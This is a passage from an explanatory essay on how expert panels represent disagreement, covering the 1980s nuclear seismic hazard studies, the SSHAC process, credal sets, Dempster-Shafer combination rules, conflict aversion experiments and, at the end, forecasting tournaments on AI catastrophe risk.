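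In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, covered most of the same sites. Both published their main results in 1989. The NRC's 2012 report *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* describes how differently the two groups used their experts.

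| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on earthquake sources | Individuals | Teams with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist |
| Ground motion | A panel of five experts | A weighted combination of models, chosen by the project's analysts |
| Contact between experts | No workshops, and no encouragement to discuss their answers | Workshops on the data and rival hypotheses |

At most of the 56 sites the studies had in common, their mean hazard estimates differed significantly, while their medians were much closer. Livermore's means were systematically higher for shaking expected between once in 10,000 years and once in a million years, the range that usually contributes most to a nuclear plant's earthquake risk. People argued about the gap for years because it mattered for policy, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain it.

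One cause was a member of Livermore's ground-motion panel whose answers were far outside the range of the other four and strongly affected the mean. For example, suppose four experts expect a certain level of shaking once in 100,000 years, and a fifth expects it once in 1,000 years. The mean is about once in 4,800 years, roughly 20 times as frequent as the four expect, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. The median is still once in 100,000 years, and the logarithmic pool is about once in 40,000.

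If the fifth expert's answer were equally extreme in the other direction, at once in 10 million years, the mean would only fall to about once in 125,000 years. With very small probabilities, the linear pool gives a dissenter much more influence when their estimate is far above the others than when it is far below them.

Another cause was how Livermore combined its experts' answers about earthquake frequency. Seismologists use the formula log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*, where *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude *M*. The values of *a* and *b* are linked, because a steeper line must start higher to fit the small earthquakes on record. For example, *a* = 3 with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2.6 with *b* = 0.9 both give one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. If an analyst treats *a* and *b* as unrelated and combines *a* = 3 with *b* = 0.9, she gets 2.5 times as many. At magnitude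 6 or more, she gets 2.5 times as many as the second pair gives and four times as many as the first. This combination raises the mean even if no expert believes it.

Livermore's researchers built a combined ground-motion model in 1993, which largely dealt with the unusual expert, and the NRC published updated results in 1994. The two groups' estimates still differed. The NRC had already begun a programme in 1991 to check that existing plants could withstand the revised hazard estimates, without waiting for the experts to agree.

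### The 1997 process for representing a divided field

In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Some of those involved wanted it to resolve the conflict between the two studies, but the committee instead recommended a better method. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that differences between hazard studies came mainly from their procedures and not from the science.

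They distinguish four things on which experts might reach consensus:

1. The same model or value.
2. The same probability distribution.
3. A combined distribution that represents the panel.
4. A combined distribution that represents the whole informed scientific community.

Budnitz and colleagues aim for agreement about what the whole field thinks, because it is potentially the easiest kind to reach and because they think public policy should rest on the field's knowledge, not on the opinions of whoever joined the panel. For example, all ten members of panel B could agree that informed engineers are evenly divided between 5% and 95%, even though they themselves disagree about the dam.

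For the most complex questions, a facilitator leads a panel of experts through two stages. In the first, each expert examines all the credible models and data and gives an estimate with its uncertainty. The experts present and challenge the evidence at workshops, where the facilitator looks for the exact source of each disagreement and clears up misunderstandings. In the second stage, each expert estimates what the whole community would conclude if everyone in it had the same information and chance to discuss it.

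The committee tried parts of this process at its own workshops. Even after a thorough discussion, the experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could have only one. But when they were asked to divide weight among all the models, they chose very similar weights. Much of their disagreement had come from having to choose a single model. A chair could try the same with panel B by asking each engineer how much weight the washing-out and swelling accounts deserve. If the engineers all choose similar weights, the panel is less divided than it first appeared.

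If the panel can't agree on a combined distribution, the facilitator has to produce one. Budnitz and colleagues prefer equal weights, provided that the experts are equally credible and rely on each other's data and models to the same degree, and that the panel is a fair sample of the field. Otherwise the facilitator can use unequal weights, or judge the arguments without fixed weights and publish the reasons along with the individual answers.

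The committee also wanted to stop one weakly supported opinion from dominating the mean. It defined an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert had treated earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale as certain throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this opinion a weight of one-fifth, but the facilitator can reduce that to one-hundredth if only one in a hundred specialists holds it. In the invented example above, the same change would move the mean from once in 4,800 years to about once in 50,000 years.

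This rule exempts unusual opinions that have good support, which is an important protection for dissenters. But the facilitator and the other panel members decide whether the support is good, so the majority still judges the minority. The weight of one-hundredth also comes from a headcount, in this case of the whole field, so Keith's objection applies to it. Budnitz and colleagues can answer that they set out to represent what the field believes, not to decide who is right. But a regulator who uses the result as the probability of dangerous shaking also has to assume that the field's opinions are a good guide to the truth.

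The National Academies reviewed the committee's work and credited it with substantial contributions to hazard analysis. They also noted that its central theme was how to obtain and combine expert opinion. The process has since become standard for major nuclear projects. In its 2012 guidelines, the NRC describes the goal as capturing the "center, body, and range" of the informed community's views.

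## Mathematics that separates conflict from ignorance

A single probability distribution can show that a question is very uncertain, but not whether the experts disagree or are each unsure. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed richer ways to represent opinions, some of which distinguish conflict from ignorance. A simple test is whether a method can distinguish panel B, whose ten engineers are split between 5% and 95%, from panel C, whose engineers all give the range from 5% to 95%.

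### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probabilities, used when a single number would be too precise. Its smallest and largest values for an event are the event's lower and upper probabilities. Panel C's credal set contains every probability of failure from 5% to 95%, while Panel B's contains only 5% and 95%, so the two sets differ at this point.

Many researchers then fill in the values in between. They require a credal set to be convex, which means that if it contains two distributions, it must also contain every weighted average of them. If an analyst gives weight *w* to panel B's higher answer, the average is:

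0.05 × (1 − *w*) + 0.95 × *w* = 0.05 + 0.9*w*

As *w* goes from 0 to 1, this takes every value from 5% to 95%, and panel B's set becomes identical to panel C's. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the definition of a credal set doesn't require adding these intermediate values. But leaving them out doesn't help tell the panels apart if the report prints only the lower and upper probabilities, which are the same either way, as *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) notes.

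To preserve the difference, the analyst has to keep each opinion and the number of people who hold it. A panel with nine members at 5% and one at 95% has the same interval as panel B. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns that one outlier can stretch a credal set in this way. According to *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026), a credal set also has no unique single-number measure of uncertainty. The obvious candidate, the width of the interval, is 90 percentage points for both panels.

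One argument for filling in the set is that doing so doesn't affect a choice between two options. If both camps on panel B think repairing the dam is better than leaving it alone, anyone whose probability lies between theirs would agree. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) explains that filling in the set can matter when there are three options. Suppose a collapse would cost the owner $100 million. Rebuilding costs $50 million and removes the risk, while a partial repair costs $15 million and halves the loss. On average, doing nothing is cheapest if the probability of collapse is 5%, and rebuilding is cheapest if it is 95%. The partial repair is cheapest only between 30% and 70%, so nobody on panel B would choose it, but filling in the set makes it a defensible choice.

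Filling in can also remove something the experts agree on. Suppose two engineers both believe that two floodgates fail independently, but one gives each gate a 10% chance of failing and the other gives each 90%. They put the chance that both fail at 1% and 81%, which averages 41%. But each gate's average chance of failing is 50%, and two independent gates with that chance would both fail only 25% of the time, so the averaged forecast no longer treats the failures as independent.

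In *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, Corani and Mignatti (2014) built credal sets from the answers of three experts. To predict where Alpine marmots dig their burrows, they asked how probable it was that each of six land features belonged in the model. For slope, one expert answered 50%, another 70 to 95%, and the third 5 to 10%. Corani and Mignatti merged these answers into a range of 5 to 95% and described it as substantial ignorance, although two of the experts had given fairly definite, opposing answers. Elsewhere in the study, they used the same range to represent almost no prior knowledge.

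The merged ranges were still more useful than their midpoints because they let Corani and Mignatti identify the predictions that depended on which prior opinion the model started from. A model that used only the midpoints got about 60% of those predictions right, not much better than chance. Data from more than 9,000 plots of land then settled the disagreement about slope, with every version of the model giving slope a probability of almost 1.

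### Mass, conflict and Zadeh's example

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents ignorance separately. An expert divides a total belief of 1, called mass, among single answers and sets of possible answers. *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) gives the example of an urn of white, black and red marbles. Someone who knows only that a third of the marbles are white puts a mass of 1/3 on "white" and 2/3 on "black or red". Mass on the set of all possible answers measures ignorance.

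The belief in an answer is the mass assigned to it alone, and its plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. A member of panel C can put 0.05 on "fails", 0.05 on "holds" and 0.90 on "either", which gives failure a belief of 0.05 and a plausibility of 0.95. A member of panel B puts 0.05 on one answer and 0.95 on the other, with nothing on "either".

To combine two experts, an analyst multiplies each of one expert's masses by each of the other's. Each product goes to whatever answers the two sets have in common. Some pairs have none in common, and the sum of their products is the conflict, *K*:

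*K* = Σ *m*₁(*A*) × *m*₂(*B*), over all pairs of sets *A* and *B* with no answer in common

Dempster's rule discards this conflict and divides the remaining masses by 1 − *K*, so that they add up to 1 again.

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published a famous objection to the rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

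| | Meningitis, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Concussion, 0.99** | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
| **Tumour, 0.01** | Conflict, 0.0099 | Tumour, 0.0001 |

The three conflicting products add up to *K* = 0.9999. Only the tumour's 0.0001 is left, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. Under Dempster's rule, the tumour is now certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. A reader who saw only the result would not know that the doctors had disagreed.

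### Where the conflict goes

Ronald Yager's rule multiplies the masses in the same way but moves the conflict to the set of all possible answers. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes this rule alongside one that Philippe Smets proposed as part of his transferable belief model. Smets's rule leaves the conflict on the empty set, which contains no answers.

| Rule | Mass on tumour | Ignorance | Conflict |
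|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | 0 | Discarded |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Turned into ignorance |
| Smets | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 |

Yager's result is much safer for the patient than Dempster's, but it makes the doctors look as though they had no opinion. The same happens with the dam. If an analyst uses Yager's rule to combine the opinions of one engineer from each of panel B's camps, failure has a belief of 4.75% and a plausibility of 95.25%, which is almost exactly what a single member of panel C would have said.

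Smets's rule does separate these panels. The table shows the conflict under this rule, first between two members of each panel (one from each camp in panel B) and then among all ten.

| Panel | Conflict, two members | Ignorance, two members | Conflict, ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (all say 50%) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.998 |
| B (5% against 95%) | 0.905 | 0 | More than 0.999 |
| C (all say 5% to 95%) | 0.005 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

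Panel A's result is a problem because its members agree completely. Ha-Duong explains it with two scientists who each toss a fair coin many times. Both conclude that heads has a probability of 50%, but their tosses, compared one by one, would differ half the time. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, argues that *K* does not truly measure conflict between experts. It is usually positive even when their opinions are identical, and it grows as more experts join. With ten members, *K* is practically the same for a unanimous panel as for a split one.

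Martin prefers to start from the distance between two experts' masses. For two ordinary probabilities on a yes/no question, his distance is the difference between them, so it is 0.9 between panel B's camps and 0 within panels A and C. But it is about 0.67 between an engineer who says 5% and one who puts all her mass on "either", even though the second hasn't contradicted the first. Martin corrects for this by multiplying the distance by a factor that shrinks the more the experts' sets of answers overlap. In the more lenient of his two versions, panel B's conflict would be zero, because both camps put some mass on each answer.

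A large mass on the empty set can also mean that the right answer was missing from the list, a possibility Smets allowed for. In Zadeh's example, the patient would then have a fourth illness. An official who sees a conflict of 0.9999 therefore has to ask whether the experts contradict each other or have all overlooked something. If she needs a probability to act on, Smets's method divides by 1 − *K*, which removes the conflict from the result and makes the tumour certain again.

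### The defence of Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule assumes that both sources are reliable. One doctor rules out concussion by giving it no mass, and the other rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, the tumour is the only diagnosis left, however unlikely it seemed. Other methods, such as a logarithmic pool of the two doctors' probabilities, would also make the tumour certain.

The result is therefore very sensitive to the zeros. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, found that Dempster's rule could give very different results for a zero and a very small value. If each doctor moves 0.01 from the favoured diagnosis to the one the other doctor favours, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 49.7% each, and the tumour only 0.5%.

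Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault in Zadeh's example lay in Zadeh's model of the situation. R Project's *Zadeh Example* develops this defence. It assumes that one doctor is choosing only between meningitis and a tumour, that the other is choosing only between concussion and a tumour, and that at least one of them is right. Dempster's rule then puts a mass of 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", which is what most people would conclude. Critics reply in *DSmT* that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. Haenni did change the problem, but the original requires two reliable doctors who have each confidently excluded the other's diagnosis, and a hospital faced with that disagreement would first question those premises.

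An analyst can also express doubt about the doctors directly by moving some of each one's mass to "any of the three". If she treats each as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour 1%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to making this repair after an odd result appears. It adds that no theory establishes how much conflict is too much, so an analyst with a limit of 0.70 would accept a result at 0.6999 and reject one at 0.7001. A low *K* may not be reassuring either, since *On the behavior of Dempster's rule of combination* presents cases in which the rule responds badly despite little conflict.

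The rule's other assumption, that the opinions rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", is harder for a panel to meet. Shafer repeats this original condition in *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, and a panel that has shared its evidence no longer meets it. He points out that Bayesian updating requires the same kind of intuitive judgment about independence. This is a fair answer to critics who think his theory is less rigorous than ordinary probability, but it doesn't make the rule suitable for ten engineers who have read the same reports.

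### Sixteen climate scientists

Ha-Duong tested several of these rules on a real panel. In 1995, Morgan and Keith had interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and obtained each one's probability distribution for climate sensitivity. Ha-Duong suspected that such precise answers could hide some ignorance, so he converted each distribution into less precise masses on wider and wider ranges, keeping them consistent with the bets the expert would have made.

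When Ha-Duong combined these masses by Smets's rule, the conflict was 1.00 and the ignorance 0. One scientist had put all his probability between 0 and 1.5°C, which several others considered unlikely. Ha-Duong then tried a rule that assumes only that at least one expert is reliable. It takes the union of the experts' answers, whereas Smets's rule takes their overlap. With this second rule, the conflict was 0 and the ignorance 0.99. The choice of rule thus determined whether the 16 experts appeared to contradict each other totally or to know almost nothing.

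Ha-Duong himself proposed sorting the experts into schools of thought. He looked for common ground within each school, using a rule that doesn't count shared evidence twice, then took the union across schools. A school therefore counts the same whether it has one member or eight, which answers Keith's objection that a headcount doesn't show who is right. But the result depends on how the experts are sorted. When Ha-Duong formed four groups from the shapes of the experts' distributions, he found a plausibility of 0.61 that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C. When he merged two of the groups, it fell to 0.15.

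The four-group result also showed no conflict. It gave a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for both the range below 1.5°C and the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C. A policymaker would learn nothing about either range from these values, and would have learned more from a description of the four schools.

### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic is a variant of Dempster-Shafer theory that can start from counts of evidence. An opinion on a yes/no question consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. If *r* observations support the statement and *s* count against it, then:

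- *b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*W* is usually 2. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that a higher value means it takes more evidence to reduce the uncertainty. To get a single probability, the analyst calculates *b* + *a* × *u*, where *a* is a starting probability, often 50%, that sets the share of the uncertainty added to *b*.

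Two further measures describe problems with an opinion. Vacuity measures the lack of evidence and equals *u*. Dissonance is high when strong evidence supports incompatible answers. For a yes/no question, it equals twice the smaller of *b* and *d*.

| Observations for and against | Belief | Disbelief | Vacuity | Dissonance | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
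| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 1 and 99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |

Three of these opinions project to 50%, so the probability alone doesn't distinguish them. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) reports that entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, doesn't either. Vacuity and dissonance do distinguish them. The row with one observation on each side has some vacuity and some dissonance, since even a small amount of evidence can conflict.

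Suppose half of panel B's engineers rely on records of 100 similar dams, of which 5 failed, and the other half rely on records of 100 different dams, of which 95 failed. If the chair averages their counts, she gets 50 failures and 50 non-failures, with a vacuity of 0.02 and a dissonance of 0.98. Panel C's members each have a belief of 0.05 and a disbelief of 0.05, so their average has a vacuity of 0.90 and a dissonance of 0.10. Subjective logic therefore passes the test.

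But the chair has to choose the right way to combine the counts. Cumulative fusion adds them, on the assumption that each expert has independent evidence. If she used it for panel C, vacuity would fall from 0.90 to 0.47 just because ten people had said the same thing.

Subjective logic still doesn't distinguish panel A from panel B. If all ten engineers on panel A had the same records of 100 dams, 50 of which failed, the average would again be 50 for and 50 against, with a dissonance of 0.98. A hundred tosses of a fair coin would also give 0.98 if half came up heads, without any disagreement about the coin. Dissonance measures conflict in the evidence, and experts can agree unanimously that the evidence conflicts, as the US Preventive Services Task Force can when it issues an I statement.

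### What the experts have to supply

A credal set requires the least from experts. Each member gives a probability or a range, and the marmot study shows that specialists can do this for several questions in one interview. A range may also represent what experts know more accurately than a single number. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues gave climate scientists a series of choices to test whether ordinary probabilities could describe what they knew about climate sensitivity, and concluded that existing surveys may understate the experts' uncertainty. If a chair requires single numbers, the answers from a panel like C may look like those from a panel like A.

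Under Dempster-Shafer theory, experts assign mass to combinations of answers, which is an unfamiliar task. A question with seven possible answers has 127 combinations. Ha-Duong wrote in 2008 that methods for eliciting masses directly were less developed than those for probabilities. He used distributions that the scientists had given 13 years earlier, so nobody had asked them how much belief to leave uncommitted.

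Subjective logic works best when there are observations to count. An engineer can count failed dams, but someone has to decide how similar a dam must be to be included, and how many observations a laboratory test of the clay is worth. Researchers have applied vacuity and dissonance mainly to neural networks, whose training data supply the counts, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021). Others use subjective logic to assess arguments that a system is safe. Neither use shows how well a panel of experts would express its judgments as belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

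A chair can get much of the benefit without these rules by printing each member's range. The average width of the ranges shows how unsure the members are, and the gaps between them show how far they disagree. For the slope of the marmots' valley, the three experts' ranges averaged 10 percentage points wide, while the merged range was 90 points wide, so most of what Corani and Mignatti called ignorance was disagreement.

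## How readers respond to reported disagreement

When the dam's owner reads each member's range, she may react to the disagreement itself, for instance by trusting the engineers less or spending more to protect herself. Psychologists and economists have tested such reactions by giving people either two sources that contradict each other or two that agree on a vague answer, which is roughly the difference between panels B and C. Communication researchers more often compare a message that reports disagreement with one that doesn't. Their results are relevant to an old argument that panels should not disclose their disagreements.

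### Conflict aversion

Many people prefer a bet with a known probability to one with an unknown probability, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Conflict aversion applies when both options have unknown probabilities. In three studies, Smithson (1999), *Conflict aversion*, found that people generally prefer vague messages on which two sources agree to conflicting messages from the same, equally believable sources. An owner with ambiguity aversion would rather have a firm, agreed figure than either panel B's or panel C's report. If she is also conflict averse, she would prefer panel C's report to panel B's.

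People had a marked preference for sources that agreed when the outcome was good, but were almost evenly split when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very probable, or a good one improbable, they tended to prefer sources that conflicted, perhaps because they liked the chance that the more hopeful source was right. But they rated conflicting sources as less credible whether the outcome was good or bad.

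Smithson suggests two explanations. Conflict may make people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can accept a vague answer and simply remain uncertain.

A reader can reasonably draw different conclusions from experts who disagree and experts who all give the same wide range, though he treats the two messages as equally informative. If one engineer says 5% and another says 95%, at least one of them is badly wrong about what the evidence supports, whereas two engineers who both say "5% to 95%" may both be right. A reader who thinks less of the first pair is mistaken only if she takes an error on a hard question as proof of incompetence.

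Conflict aversion may also depend on seeing conflicting and vague messages together. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people choosing between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one treated conflicting sources and a vague range alike. When they chose directly between a conflicting lottery and an otherwise identical vague one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. The dam's owner gets only one report, so the results of the direct choice probably overstate her aversion to conflict.

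### What insurers charge

Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more still when the uncertainty came from conflicting estimates rather than a single imprecise estimate.

An American experiment gave a less clear result. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at insurance companies, most of them actuaries, to price fire, flood and hurricane cover for homes that would each produce a $100,000 claim if badly damaged. Two risk-modelling firms supplied the yearly probability of damage, and each participant received a different kind of estimate for each hazard. The table shows the average one-year premium, using a geometric mean to limit the effect of a few very high answers.

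| | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Across all three hazards, insurers charged 25% more when experts agreed on a range than when they agreed on an estimate of 1%, and 30% more when experts gave conflicting estimates. The 4.5% difference between conflict and an agreed range could easily have arisen by chance. Insurers charged less under conflict than under an agreed range for fire, and more for flood and hurricane, but only the fire difference was statistically significant.

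Part of the increase over the agreed 1% may reflect a higher average probability rather than a dislike of uncertainty. An insurer who averages 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which by itself justifies a premium 25% higher. Cabantous and colleagues subtracted the average expected loss from each premium and still found larger margins when the probability was uncertain. However, they used an expected loss of $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. With the correct figure, the mean margin is $857 for an agreed range and $823 for conflict, compared with $632 for an agreed 1%. The comparison between conflict and an agreed range is unaffected, because both have the same average probability.

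Insurers also judged whether the firms were competent. For fire, all of them thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, compared with 79% when the firms agreed on a range and 60% when their estimates conflicted. Yet insurers charged less for conflicting estimates than for an agreed range, so greater doubt about the firms did not lead to a higher price. For flood, every insurer who saw conflicting estimates agreed that the probability was very hard to estimate, and 76% still thought both firms competent. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and may expect experts to agree about them. A panel might therefore protect its reputation by explaining why its question is hard.

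### How lay readers use conflicting projections

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, tested how people read projections of sea-level rise at ports in southern California. In the first of two studies, 130 students in New York saw three pairs of forecasts for the next 50 years:

- **Conflict:** one expert says 10 inches and the other says 40.
- **Agreed range:** both experts say 10 to 40 inches.
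- **Mixed:** one says 10 to 25 inches and the other says 25 to 40.

The students gave a best guess and a range for each pair, and could buy insurance against being wrong. They were most confident with the agreed range and least confident with the conflict. With the agreed range, 5% were ready to buy insurance at almost any price, compared with 9% under conflict. In a side-by-side comparison, they also rated the agreed range as more credible, more complete and more likely to be accurate. Direct comparison can't explain all of the difference in confidence, because it remained when Benjamin and Budescu looked only at the first pair each student saw.

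A second study of 937 adults, most of them from a national survey panel, produced similar confidence and credibility ratings, though the difference in insurance purchases was no longer significant. It also tested 30 mixed pairs. Participants rated a pair much like an agreed range when the experts' ranges overlapped, and much like a conflict when the ranges only touched or were separate. Readers might find the two camps on panel B more credible if they gave honest ranges that overlapped than if each gave one precise number. But the chair shouldn't ask the camps to widen their ranges to seem more credible, because that would hide how far apart they are.

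Conflict also affected how well people used the forecasts. When the experts agreed on a range, the students' own ranges typically ran from about 10 to 40 inches, as the experts' did. When the experts conflicted, the students gave narrower ranges, so many left out values that one of the experts considered the most likely. For their best guesses, they in effect averaged the two forecasts and chose values near 25 inches, which neither expert had predicted. Panels that report a split verdict may need to tell readers that none of their members supports the middle value.

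A brief note on the source of a disagreement may not be enough to change how readers respond. Benjamin and Budescu told some students that the experts had used the same climate model and told others that the experts had used different models. This made no difference to any of the answers.

These experiments don't establish a general difference between professionals and lay readers. The French actuaries showed conflict aversion, while the American insurers showed none overall. The insurers and the students can be compared most closely on confidence, which both groups rated on a seven-point scale. The insurers were about equally confident in their premiums under conflict (3.16) and with an agreed range (3.11), whereas the students were less confident under conflict. Professional experience could explain this difference, but the two groups also had different tasks. A person's role may matter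 too. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance* (1989), actuaries and other economically trained people set prices both as insurance firms and as consumers, and were more averse to ambiguity as firms. That comparison did not include conflicting estimates.

### Trust, belief and support for policy

Most members of the public never see rival forecasts. They read news stories that either say scientists disagree or leave it out. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) collected 68 experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty, with almost 39,000 participants. They separated disagreement from gaps in knowledge, numerical error ranges and the general possibility that science will change. Error ranges had positive effects or none. Disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects. They conclude that it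 never had a positive effect, but their table lists one exception, an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which reported disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge.

Gustafson and Rice list 17 publications in which disagreement had a negative effect, meaning any fall in belief in a message, in its credibility or in willingness to follow its advice. In ten of them, readers came away thinking that scientists were less certain. Trust in the source or the credibility of the message fell in only four. Readers who conclude that scientists are less certain have understood the message if scientists really do disagree, but are mistaken if they don't, as with the claim that vaccines cause autism. The review can't show how often readers understood correctly, because it left out experiments that measured comprehension.

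More recent reviews also suggest that the average effects are small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that disagreement had a negative effect of 0.12 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if one compared a random reader who had heard about the disagreement with a random reader who hadn't, the second would give the more favourable answer about 53% of the time. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found no overall effect on trust in 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. They looked at uncertainty of all kinds, so their result doesn't rule out a small loss of trust from disagreement.

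The effect of reporting disagreement can vary by topic and reader in ways that an average does not show. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, an experiment with 2,247 Americans, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that reported disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or machinery hazards. Their later review describes an experiment by Nan and Daily in which a report of disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so.

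Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, told 1,000 Americans about different levels of scientific agreement on an environmental problem and found that even modest dissent reduced support for action. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed that nearly all scientists agreed. Gustafson and Rice, who describe this research as two experiments with 3,331 participants, report that the effect depended on trust. People who trusted scientists became more supportive as agreement rose from 60% to 80% and 98%, but those who distrusted them became less supportive. Gustafson and Rice suggest that the second group may have seen near-unanimity as collusion.

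### The argument for hiding disagreement

A panel that wants the public to act on its advice could take Aklin and Urpelainen's result as a reason to say nothing about its dissenters. It could also point out that opponents of a policy will exploit any split. *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011) cites research showing that organised opponents of climate laws tried to convince Americans that climate scientists widely disagreed. In the paper's own survey, people who believed that scientists disagreed were less certain that the planet was warming and less supportive of climate policy. This correlation doesn't show that the belief reduced their support, since people who already oppose a policy may be more willing to believe that scientists are divided.

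People can exploit reported disagreement, but the climate campaign exaggerated the disagreement among scientists who largely agreed. Keeping quiet about real splits would not have stopped the campaign and might even have helped it, because a panel that always presents a united front cannot show that it is united on a particular question. If the panel regularly publishes its members' answers, a count of 98 to 2 is evidence against a claim that the field is split. Panels can also warn readers in advance that someone may try to mislead them. Gustafson and Rice list two climate experiments in which such a warning removed the effect of reported dissent on people's estimates of how certain scientists were.

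Hiding a disagreement can also change readers' decisions. Suppose the two firms in the American insurance experiment had disagreed, with estimates of 0.5% and 2%, but sent only a joint estimate of 1%, the geometric mean. Judging by the averages in the table, insurers would have charged $1,281 instead of $1,668, or 23% less. They might have trusted the firms more, but they would have taken on the risk at a price they would not have accepted with the full information. Replacing the two estimates with a "low confidence" label doesn't reliably solve this problem, since even many IPCC authors read such labels as a change in the probability.

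Defenders of openness add that readers who discover a hidden disagreement later may lose more trust than if they had been told about it at the start. That is plausible, but the experiments described here don't test it directly, because they measure reactions to what people have just read. Gustafson and Rice's review also excluded studies that presented messages in sequence. The indirect evidence is mixed. The review cites experiments in which people trusted scientists more when they admitted the limits of their findings, but admitting a limitation is different from reporting a dispute. The reaction of distrustful people to near-unanimity is more relevant, because it suggests that apparent agreement can arouse suspicion even before anyone finds a hidden dissenter.

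The choice also depends on how likely the disagreement is to become public anyway. If later discovery would reduce trust three times as much as disclosure would, hiding the disagreement preserves more trust on average only when the chance of discovery is below one in three. A private adviser might expect to stay below that threshold, but a public panel is more exposed because former members give interviews and outsiders can demand its records, as U.S. Right to Know did when it sued for the intelligence memo on the origin of COVID-19.

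## Disagreement in forecasts and scientific assessments of AI

The two firms in the American insurance experiment gave estimates that differed by a factor of four. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe have differed by a factor of more than 100, and weeks of structured argument barely narrowed the gap. Forecasting researchers have measured such disagreements in some detail. Reports by scientific panels on AI, which governments are more likely to read, give far less information about disagreement among panel members or within their fields.

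### Two attempts to bring forecasters together

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. They forecast first alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute also offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

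The table shows the median forecasts on AI at the end of the tournament.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

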